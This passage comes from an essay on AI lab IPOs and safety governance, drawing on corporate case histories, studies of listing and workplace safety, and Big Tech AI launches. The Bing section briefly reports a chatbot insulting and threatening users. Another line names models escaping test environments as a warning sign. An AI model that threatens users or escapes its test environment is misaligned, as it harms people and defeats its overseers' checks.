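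People also disagree about who was to blame at Ben & Jerry's. Magnum blames Mittal, whom it accuses of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. In The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026), Cohen accuses Magnum of ruining the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump, while Magnum insists that the company is still a "bold voice for social justice". If either Magnum or Cohen is right, the same structure might have worked with a different chair or a more tolerant owner.

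The damage to Unilever is uncertain too. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion in July 2021, but the company published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino's figure of $20 billion to $26 billion covers several months, during which Unilever had other troubles. Jope left after Peltz arrived and after a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK. The dispute over Israel certainly cost Unilever money and distracted the company, but much of the fall in its market value probably had other causes.

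Three companies are also far too few to estimate how often guardians fail. With two failures among the three, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 9% to 99%. Even if the true rate were only 9%, three companies picked at random would include at least two failures about one time in 40. Counting by time looks more reassuring, with two breakdowns in about 29 combined years. Neither calculation deserves much weight, since the companies differ so much and Fried and Reiter included them because their missions conflict with profit.

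Fried discloses that he was once an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers. He doesn't identify the dispute or the side that hired him. The events are well documented, so his involvement matters more for the paper's judgements about fault than for its facts.

### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' treatment of workers, communities and the environment. Its managers took the certification seriously, but no one was appointed to guard the company's mission. When Etsy listed in April 2015 at $16 a share, it was one of the first certified companies to go public. The shares closed at $30 on the first day but fell below the offering price within months.

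In May 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, published complaints about the company's spending and weak performance. The same day, Etsy reported a small quarterly loss, announced job cuts and said that Josh Silverman, a board member with a background in online retail and payments, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive. Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, then disclosed stakes. By the end of June, Etsy had announced job cuts totalling more than a fifth of its workforce.

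B Lab's rules required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certificate. At the time, Delaware law required holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve such a change. Etsy decided in November 2017 not to try, and let the certificate lapse.

Etsy's shareholders changed the company's priorities quickly, without taking it over or winning a shareholder vote. The board made the decisions, but investors with a few per cent of the shares had made its earlier priorities hard to defend.

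Etsy didn't abandon its mission, though. It began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries in 2019, and its sellers' total sales roughly tripled between 2017 and 2020, helped by the pandemic. Many sellers were better off, even after Etsy raised its commission from 3.5% to 5% in 2018. Etsy had already begun to loosen its commitment to handmade goods in 2013, two years before the listing, when it allowed sellers to use outside manufacturers.

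### Danone

Danone, the French maker of yogurt and bottled water, had been listed for decades when it adopted a formal mission in June 2020. It used a 2019 French law that allows a company to write social and environmental goals into its articles and become an *entreprise à mission*. A committee must monitor the company's progress, and an independent body must verify it. More than 99% of the votes cast at Danone's annual meeting supported the change. The chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

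The pandemic then hurt sales of bottled water, and Danone's shares fell by about a quarter in 2020, while those of competitors such as Nestlé did much better. Faber announced up to 2,000 job cuts. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, which together owned only a few per cent of the company, called for new leadership. Bluebell complained that Faber had not struck the right balance between shareholder returns and sustainability.

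Danone's board first tried a compromise in which Faber would stay as chairman. It removed him from both jobs in March 2021, nine months after the vote.

The new managers kept the mission in the articles, so shareholders may have objected only to poor results. But the status gave the mission committee no say over who ran the company, and Faber, the person most committed to the mission, lost his job. Shareholders may support a mission almost unanimously when it costs them nothing and then judge the chief executive on the share price. Anthropic's co-founders have far more protection than Faber did, because public shareholders can't elect a majority of its board.

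### Google

Google listed in August 2004 with protection that Etsy and Danone lacked. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and chief executive Eric Schmidt held about 38% of the votes through shares with ten votes each, and all the directors and executives together held about 61%. The founders' share of the vote later rose above half, partly because other insiders' shares lost their extra votes when sold.

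The founders explained the purpose of this control in a letter in the prospectus. They promised to ignore quarterly targets, make risky long-term investments and do good things for the world even if that reduced short-term profit. The prospectus also prominently featured the company's motto, "Don't Be Evil", which, as Ortutay notes, was not legally binding.

Google has largely kept its promises about time horizons. Its parent company, Alphabet, still doesn't publish quarterly profit forecasts, and it has spent billions of dollars on projects that weren't expected to make a profit soon, such as self-driving cars. This is the best evidence from any of these companies that founder control can protect a listed company from short-termism.

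Google's record on its ethical promises is more mixed. It opened a censored search engine in China in 2006, then stopped censoring it in 2010 after hackers attacked the company, giving up most of a huge market. In 2018, Google employees discovered that the company was working on another censored search engine for China, which it dropped after they protested. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In 2025, Google withdrew a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

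Outside shareholders didn't have the votes to force any of these choices. Page and Brin could have blocked these choices, but they either approved or paid little attention after stepping back from daily management in 2019. Founder control lets a mission survive pressure from investors, but it doesn't stop the founders or their managers from changing their minds. Anthropic's structure is closer to Google's than to Danone's in this respect, although Anthropic also has the Trust.

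### Owners that live on the profits

Some listed companies have had a charitable owner for decades without a crisis like OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter look at two of them, the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and conclude that they offer OpenAI's future shareholders little reassurance.

A charitable trust controls about 80% of the votes at Hershey and spends its income on a school for children in need. Its trustees choose their own successors. They have a duty to fund the school, and they would breach it by choosing directors who put other aims ahead of profit. The school's interests therefore usually match those of other shareholders.

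However, their interests are not identical. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell the company so that the school's money wouldn't all depend on chocolate, and the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect local jobs. The trustees gave up and the shares fell back to $65. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. State officials who supervise a charity may thus have aims of their own, including the two attorneys general who help to protect OpenAI's mission.

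The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes. It exists to give the business a stable base and to fund science, medical research and humanitarian work. Keeping control is enough to achieve the first aim, because it rules out a hostile takeover, but the funding depends on dividends.

The foundation has used its power over the company. Novo Nordisk lost more than half its market value after mid-2024 as a competitor overtook it in weight-loss drugs. In October 2025 the company's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on how much of the board to replace. The foundation's own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, replaced him as chairman. Although the foundation has a mission, it acted against the board to strengthen the business, which most other shareholders also wanted.

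Other companies with a charitable owner or a mission trust avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. Fried and Reiter give Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla as examples. A frontier lab could hardly copy them now, because it has already sold most of its shares to pay for computing.

### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

Ortutay notes that few public benefit corporations are listed, and all of them are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. The three she names have stated purposes that are easily compatible with their businesses.

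| Company | Listed | Public benefit, in brief | Likely cost of pursuing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeva Systems, software for drug companies | 2013 | More productive industries and good jobs | Small, since customers pay for productivity |
| Lemonade, insurance | 2020 | Charitable giving as part of insurance | A small share of revenue |
| Warby Parker, glasses | 2021 | Better access to eye care | Donated glasses, which also attract customers |

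Veeva listed as an ordinary company and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, soon after Delaware stopped requiring a two-thirds vote for such conversions. Its shareholders approved the change by a very large majority, which suggests that public investors don't always resist a legal duty to consider people other than shareholders.

Lemonade has tested its investors' patience more severely. Its shares rose from $29 at the IPO to more than $180 in early 2021, then fell below $15 by the end of 2022. The company was losing money, yet it remained a PBC and kept giving to charity. In 2023 it gave about $2 million, roughly half a per cent of its revenue. Ending the donations would have annoyed customers and barely reduced the losses, so investors had little reason to demand it.

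The record of these three companies shows that a PBC can go public, survive a collapse in its share price and keep its legal form. But none of them has had to withdraw its main product because of its public purpose, so their record is very weak evidence about what shareholders would do if the public benefit required a large sacrifice.

### When the mission stops the main product

Pursuing the mission costs most of these companies a modest and predictable amount. By 2025, Ben & Jerry's was giving its foundation about $5 million a year, a trivial sum for Unilever. The dispute over Israel became so bitter partly because the board's decision threatened Unilever's reputation far beyond one ice cream brand.

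A lab's mission may cost it little for years and then require it to stop selling the product that brings in most of its revenue. If Anthropic withdrew its models for three months, it would lose about $17 billion in revenue at its recent rate of sales, while most of its computing bills continued. Warby Parker can scale back its mission in a bad year by donating fewer glasses, but a lab can't make a dangerous model safe by withdrawing it only partly.

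The benefits of stopping would also go mostly to people outside the company. Hershey's trustees can defend a decision by pointing to the school's income, and Lemonade can point to loyal customers. If a lab's guardians prevent a disaster, nobody will be able to see that it would have happened. They would have to defend a visible loss without being able to show the benefit, while investors and staff suggested they were wrong and a competitor's successful launch might make them look wrong too.

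Fried told Gioino that others might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. Whether those years tested the structure would depend on what happened in them. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever avoided an open break for two decades, until the directors made a decision that Unilever would not accept.

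## Statistical studies of listed and private companies

Economists have used patents, tax returns, injury records and mine inspections covering thousands of companies to study what usually happens when companies list, which a few case histories can't show. Their results conflict, partly because it is hard to separate the effect of listing from other differences between listed and private companies.

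### Why a simple comparison misleads

Companies choose when to list, and they tend to do so when they are doing well. Suppose later patents usually cite each of a company's patents ten times. One year, a breakthrough raises the average to 20, and the company lists because of it. Its later patents then average the usual ten. Measured by citations, the quality of its research would appear to halve after the IPO, even though the IPO had no effect.

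Comparing listed companies with private ones can mislead, because the two groups differ in size, age and industry. Researchers can match similar companies, but only on recorded characteristics. A better test requires an outside event that causes some companies to list and keeps similar ones private.

### Research and investment

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, used swings in the Nasdaq index to study how going public affects a company's research. If share prices fall in the months after a company files for an IPO, it is more likely to withdraw and stay private, but a two-month dip in the market shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of its research over the next five years. Bernstein therefore compared companies that filed in the same year but faced different market conditions after filing. The companies filed between 1985 and 2003 and owned nearly 40,000 patents,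 according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013).

To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose 90% of companies complete their IPOs when the market holds up and 70% when it falls, and that the first group later earns 8% fewer citations per patent than the second. If the market affects citations only by changing whether companies list, then the 20-point difference in listing caused the 8% difference in citations, so listing itself reduces citations per patent by 8%/0.20, or 40%.

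Bernstein's actual estimate was also a 40% fall, measured against other patents from the same year and field. The number of patents didn't change. Inventors who stayed did less original work and key inventors were more likely to leave, although the companies attracted new ones. The companies also bought other businesses, whose patents made up almost a third of the buyers' portfolios within five years.

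This is the best evidence that listing itself changes how a company behaves. Market swings when companies were not deciding whether to list had no such effect on their research. The reason for the change is less certain. Managers worried about their jobs may have preferred projects that investors could easily understand, or the new money may have let companies concentrate on selling their existing inventions. The size of the effect is also unsettled, since an earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), put it at 50%.

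*Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a marketing study that found a similar pattern in product launches. Companies introduced more new products after an IPO, but less groundbreaking ones. An AI lab that made the same shift after going public might drop speculative alignment research in favour of work with a more predictable payoff, and lose the people who cared most about that research.

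*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared investment more generally at listed companies and similar private ones. Its private-company database covered about 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011 (Asker and Ljungqvist, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*). The listed companies invested substantially less, and their investment responded less when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which fits Stein's model of short-termism.

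The study also followed companies that listed without raising money, purely so that existing owners could sell. These companies responded more strongly to new opportunities before listing than after it. Permanent differences between companies can't explain this change, but owners may choose to sell just when they expect growth to slow, which could also explain it. The study assumes that private companies with few owners face less short-term pressure. That is reasonable for a family business, but much less so for an AI lab whose venture investors are waiting to sell.

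*Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) found the opposite in the natural gas industry. Across 74,670 projects, private companies responded less than listed ones to better opportunities, such as higher gas prices or shale discoveries. They drilled more wells when drilling was cheap but sold expensive projects to listed companies, which could raise the money more easily. Few projects are as expensive as a frontier lab's data centres, so on this evidence listing should help a lab expand faster. However, the study covers only one industry, and a private lab can raise far more money than a private gas producer.

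Newer data from a closely related industry suggest the opposite. Song's *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* examined more than 356,000 drilling decisions from 2010 to 2023 and found that listed companies had become much less responsive than private ones to rising oil prices. Many shareholders had lost money on shale and wanted dividends instead of new wells. Stock market investors therefore don't always push for growth. If they lost faith in AI spending, they might make listed labs slow down, though safety teams could lose their budgets too.

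*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns from a representative sample of all US corporations. Listed companies invested about as much in physical capital as similar private ones, and about 50% more in research and development relative to their assets. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), also found that companies shifted investment towards research after an IPO and away from it after going private. Tax returns are probably a better record of private companies than commercial databases, but neither comparison fully accounts for the fact that companies choose when to list.

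Feldman and Bernstein could both be right if listed companies spend more on research but choose projects that are less likely to fail commercially. At an AI lab, extra research spending could pay for better tests of dangerous capabilities or for faster development of stronger models, so these studies can't show whether listing would make a lab more careful.

### Meeting the quarter's forecast

Many financial executives admit to short-termism in surveys. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 of them and interviewed 20 more. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would sacrifice long-term value to make earnings smoother. Most would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the quarter's forecast, and about 80% would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target.

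The survey dates from late 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives may have found it easier to admit to delaying a project than to manipulating the accounts. Their answers don't show how much value they gave up, or whether executives at private companies would do the same to satisfy a bank or a venture fund.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied how pressure to meet earnings forecasts affects workers. They compared analysts' forecasts for 868 listed companies with injury records from the companies' workplaces between 2002 and 2011. OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. After allowing for other differences, the rate was 5% to 15% higher in the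 first group.

Caskey and Ozel attribute the extra injuries to heavier workloads and cuts in spending. Injuries weren't most common at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that busy factories have both higher profits and more accidents. Still, something else about companies in quarters when they barely meet their forecasts may explain part of the difference.

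Analysts may also make companies safer. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. Analysts can draw attention to safety all year and still tempt a manager to cut corners in the last weeks of a quarter.

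### Injuries and pollution under different owners

Comparisons of listed and private companies give mixed results on harm. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found fewer workplace injuries at listed companies than at similar private ones. The study's online appendix gives unadjusted rates of 7.9 cases per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones.

Liang and colleagues credit the press and regulators. Journalists paid more attention to safety problems at listed companies, and injuries rose more at those companies than at private ones when local newspapers closed. Regulators also gave listed companies more unscheduled inspections and larger fines. This supports the view that scrutiny makes listed companies behave better, but much of it came from safety inspectors, and AI labs have no equivalent. Companies also record their own injuries, some perhaps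 more honestly than others.

In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) used greenhouse gas records from 2007 to 2016 and found that independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to incur penalties from the US environmental regulator. But private companies with a financial sponsor, such as a private equity fund, were no cleaner than listed ones.

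Sponsor-backed companies are the closer match for a lab like Anthropic, which had such investors long before its IPO. If the same pattern held for AI, a lab would lose most of the benefit of independence when it first took investors' money, and listing would make little further difference. Another possible explanation for the study's results is that owners who care about pollution prefer to stay independent.

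Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity funds bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. An earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), found no such fall when funds bought companies that were already private, which suggests that leaving the stock market mattered more than the new owners' skill.

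A buyout also replaces thousands of shareholders with one owner who can watch the managers closely, so relief from quarterly forecasts may not fully explain the fall in injury rates. Part of the fall may instead reflect which companies the funds chose to buy. The companies whose injury rates fell most were more likely to return to the stock market later, which suggests that public investors place some value on safety.

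So private equity owners seem to reduce injuries but not carbon emissions. One likely reason is that injuries cost the owner money, through lost working time and higher wages for dangerous jobs, while emissions mostly harm other people. A lab's owners would likewise have less reason to prevent disasters that mostly harm outsiders.

### Coal mines that changed hands

Coal mining offers the closest parallel to a rare disaster. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied 4,257 American mines, some of which changed between private and listed ownership. A mine keeps its geology and much of its technology when its owner changes, so comparing the same mine under different owners removes many of the usual differences between companies. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year, whoever owns it, and they judge how likely each violation is to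 cause an accident.

| Outcome at the same mine | Difference under a listed owner |
|---|---|
| All safety violations | 41% higher, but no clear difference after allowing for output and size |
| Violations unlikely to cause an accident | 57% higher |
| Violations highly likely to cause an accident | No clear difference |
| Deaths | 0.097 more per year, compared with an average of 0.022 |
| Coal produced per hour worked | 13.2% higher |

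Listed owners took more of the risks that rarely cause an accident, rather than more risks of every kind, and their mines produced more coal per worker. But while the average mine had one death every 45 years, listed ownership added roughly one every ten years. This estimate is imprecise because deaths are so rare, though it remained large when Gilje and Wittry excluded accidents that killed more than one miner.

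The increases in violations and productivity came in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders then struggle to tell bad luck from bad management, so managers raise output to protect their jobs. The increases were also limited to mines near the company's headquarters, perhaps because private owners cared more about the safety of their neighbours.

The companies chose to buy and sell these mines, so the findings are weaker evidence of causation than Bernstein's. A listed company might buy a mine because it sees a way to work it harder, and a private buyer with the same plan might have done as much damage. Safety wasn't clearly getting worse before the sales, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

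*Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) extended this work. It found that when mines moved from private to public ownership, production rose 11% and safety violations rose 33%, which is about 20% more violations per ton of coal. The effect was largest where ownership became most scattered and where companies relied more on bonuses. Chen and Wittry argue that scattered shareholders can't easily supervise managers and instead pay them for results, which leads managers to push the mines too hard.

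Chen and Wittry tested this using a political decision. In the mid-2010s, California and Norway made two large public funds, CalPERS and Norges Bank Investment Management, sell their shares in companies that mined thermal coal, which power stations burn. The rules didn't cover metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. Violations, production intensity and the profit targets for managers' bonuses then rose only at the thermal coal companies.

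Thermal coal was also losing customers to cheap natural gas, so the industry's decline may explain some of the difference. If the explanation is right, though, investors who sell their shares on ethical grounds can make a company more dangerous by leaving it to owners who supervise it less. Investors who worry about AI safety might do more good by owning shares in a listed lab than by avoiding them, provided they have some influence, though at Anthropic they have little.

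The two coal studies share an author and much of their data, so the second isn't an independent replication. The second study found smaller increases at companies with large, committed shareholders or independent boards, and where unions or safety enforcement were strong.

### When money is short

Evidence that investor pressure harms safety has to be weighed against evidence that a shortage of money does too. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies), its injury rate the next year rose by 5.6% of the average.

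Companies with more debt might have more injuries because they are badly run, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons outside their control: a tax break on foreign profits in 2004, the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. Something other than money might explain any one of these results, but is unlikely to explain all three.

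This supports raising capital, whether through an IPO or a private round. The choice between selling shares and borrowing matters more. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces become more dangerous when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders press it to cut costs. Anthropic's chip notes, with their penalty interest rate, could create similar pressure.

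Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices did. A mine earns more when prices are high and can afford better equipment, but each hour it stops for maintenance also costs more in lost sales. When mines received extra cash without higher prices for their own output, injuries fell.

AI labs are in a boom. The money from an IPO should make it easier for them to pay for testing, but strong demand makes each week of delay more expensive. Having more cash doesn't reduce the cost of delay, so a rich lab may hire a larger safety team and still give it less time for testing.

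### Shares with extra votes

If fear of shareholders causes short-termism, founders who can't lose their jobs should be less prone to it. There is some support for this in Bernstein's early draft, where going public reduced the originality of research less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, and fewer inventors left those companies. But a chief executive who chairs the board has much less job security than Anthropic's co-founders.

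Bradford Jordan, Soohyung Kim and Mark Liu tested the idea more directly in a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Corporate Finance*. They found that companies with more than one class of voting shares had fewer short-term investors, faced less risk of takeover, grew faster and spent more on research than similar companies with one class. But founders with ambitious plans are more likely to demand extra votes, so the shares may not have caused the growth.

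Other research finds that founder control has costs. In 2009 Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie reported that companies whose insiders held a much larger share of the votes than of the stock made worse acquisitions and paid their chief executives more. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in a 2018 working paper that investors initially valued companies with multiple share classes more highly than similar companies with a single class, but that this advantage faded within about six to nine years. Anthropic's co-founders will have an extreme gap between their votes and their ownership if they give away most of their shares and keep their votes.

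These studies measure growth, spending and shareholder value. A founder who ignores the quarterly forecast can delay a dangerous model or build it sooner, and shareholder value is a poor guide to which choice is better for the public.

### From coal mines to AI labs

Researchers can study injuries because they are common and companies have to report them. Cohn and Wardlaw count more than 3.5 million workplace injuries and illnesses a year in the United States. Nobody has a comparable record of harm from frontier models, and the worst harms that people fear haven't happened.

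Even with a perfect record of accidents, it might take decades to tell whether listing makes labs more dangerous. Suppose a private lab has a serious accident once every 50 years on average, and listing doubles the rate. Over ten years, five listed labs would have two accidents on average, but there would be about a 14% chance of none. If listing had no effect, they would have one accident on average, but there would be a 26% chance of two or more.

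Researchers would have to study warning signs instead, as Gilje and Wittry did with violations that seldom cause accidents. For a lab, these might include how long it tests each model, how often it makes exceptions to its own safety policy and how many models escape their test environments. Outsiders can't know most of these figures unless the labs choose to publish them.

Coal mining also offers evidence that disclosure might improve safety. In a 2017 paper cited by Gilje and Wittry, Christensen and co-authors studied a US law that made listed companies include mine safety records in their financial reports. Safety improved and productivity fell after the law took effect, even though the records were already public. A similar rule for AI incidents might make listing safer, although regulators would first need to agree on what counts as an incident.

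A listed lab without inspectors may have more freedom to take risks than a listed mine. When the mine safety agency closed or moved inspection offices, leaving inspectors further to travel, violations rose at mines with listed owners but not at privately owned ones. Private mine owners seemed to care about safety even when nobody was checking, perhaps because they lived nearby. A venture fund with shares in a private lab has no such tie to the people an accident would hurt, so listing a lab probably does less damage than these comparisons suggest.

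Anthropic's IPO also changed its ownership less than a typical mining company's did, and its co-founders kept control. Chen and Wittry's explanation is that scattered owners use bonuses because they can't supervise managers. It therefore fits Anthropic's top executives poorly, but it may better fit the researchers and engineers who decide how thoroughly to test a model and receive much of their pay in shares.

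## AI developers already owned by public shareholders

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were publicly traded long before they built frontier models, so their conduct is more relevant to AI labs than evidence from coal mining. But it is hard to tell which of their decisions resulted from being listed, because they also faced pressure from private competitors at the time.

### DeepMind's search for independence

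Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders didn't want a single company to control the most powerful AI, and bargained over this before selling. According to 9to5Google, summarising an article in the magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) that DeepMind might create. Google never said who sat on the board.

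DeepMind's founders kept asking for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks and that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it had lost £477 million in 2019 and its parent had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

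Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran the combined unit, gave up its daily management in August 2026, and his successor reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Several engineers told Fortune (2026) that they feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

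DeepMind's founders were vulnerable for the same reason as the directors of Ben & Jerry's, whose powers depended on a contract with the company that owned and funded the business. A private owner could have absorbed the lab just as easily, so the case is a stronger argument against selling to a large company than against listing. The 2014 agreement has never been published, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or let it lapse.

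Stock market pressure does seem to have played a part in one senior departure. Jeff Dean, who spent 27 years at Google, left in August to start a public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop. Axios reports that he expects more freedom there than at a public company, and that he said Discovery Loop might make decisions against its pure financial interest. Dean was talking mainly about scientific research, though, and Google will be one of Discovery Loop's investors.

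### The Bard launch

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but had kept it from the general public. Gizmodo reported that employees asked in December 2022 whether the company was losing its lead, and that Pichai and Dean replied that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because its mistakes would damage its reputation.

That caution was already weakening. The table draws on a *New York Times* article, which Khaleej Times reprinted, and a later Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

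| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI, a private company, releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's leaders declare a "code red". Jen Gennai, its head of AI governance, suggests that a fairness score of 80% to 85% may be enough for a launch |
| January 2023 | A leaked presentation describes a "Green Lane" for faster ethics reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" acceptable risk |
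| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 8 February 2023 | Alphabet's shares fall by nearly 9% at one point |
| March 2023 | Gennai overrules reviewers who said Bard wasn't ready, and Google opens it to the public |

Google loosened its reviews before its shares fell, so the fall can't have been the cause. The competitor that alarmed Google was a private company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Meta employees felt the same pressure in January and circulated memos asking for quicker approval of AI products.

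The share price could have affected only the last step in the table. Reuters (2023), which had found a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, attributed the $100 billion loss partly to the error and partly to fear that Google was falling behind Microsoft. The first concern is a reason to test for longer, and the second is a reason to release sooner. Google released Bard six weeks later, although an employee had called it "worse than useless" in a note that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw. The 18 current and former workers who spoke to Bloomberg blamed the race with OpenAI. Gennai said that a group of senior leaders, not she alone, had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

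Investors may have had more influence on spending on safety staff. In November 2022, TCI, a hedge fund with about $6 billion of Alphabet shares, published a letter urging the company to cut jobs. The following January, Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts, including at least three people on the responsible AI team, one of them its head of governance. TCI's letter was probably only one cause, because Alphabet was also worried about a slowing economy and many other technology companies were cutting staff at the time.

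A year later, on 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people because it was producing historically false ones. The shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday. As with the faster reviews, Google made the decision before the market reacted, but its executives had now twice seen investors respond badly to an embarrassing model.

### Late safety reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. In March 2025 it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document where developers normally report this information. On 2 April a spokesperson said more safety information was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) found a week later that Google still hadn't published a card. Google published a short card later that month and a longer report in late June. In August,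 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Google said it had tested the model before release. If so, it broke its promise about publication but not its promise about testing. People who used the model in those weeks had no way to check that claim.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, according to Fortune, but private labs did much the same. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI, then still private, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but published a model card only in August. Listing therefore doesn't seem to explain the delays. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers, public or private, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

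### Meta's change of mind on open models

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so other investors can't overrule him. In April 2024, Meta's shares fell by more than 10% in a day after he told investors that AI would take years to pay for itself, but the company kept spending on it.

For years Meta let anyone download its main models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer can't recall a model once people have copied its weights. Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open release was still safer, because more people could examine the models. On 30 July 2025 he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

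Meta published its quarterly results later that day, and its shares rose about 11% the next day. Investors were mostly responding to strong advertising revenue, but the more cautious policy clearly didn't deter them. They also had a reason to like it, because a company that keeps its weights private can charge for access. The policy served both safety and profit, so nobody outside Meta can tell which of them persuaded Zuckerberg.

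### Microsoft's limits on Bing

Microsoft has no controlling founder, which makes it more exposed to shareholder pressure than Alphabet or Meta. On 7 February 2023 it launched a version of Bing with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and its shares rose by about 4%. Within ten days, users had published long conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day.

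Microsoft restricted its Bing chatbot just after investors had rewarded the company for launching it. The restriction cost Microsoft little because Bing brought in a small part of its revenue, and the company began to relax the limits after four days. A similar restriction on Claude would cost Anthropic much more.

Microsoft's more serious lapse was testing an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. When the *New York Times* reported this in 2024, Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed it. The test took place before investors had anything to react to. Stock market pressure may still have contributed indirectly, but Microsoft had an obvious competitive motive, the chance to take search customers from Google.

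### SpaceX, xAI and Grok

Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, four months before SpaceX listed. xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation while it was still private. SpaceX is an ordinary corporation, so its directors have no legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with a public benefit.

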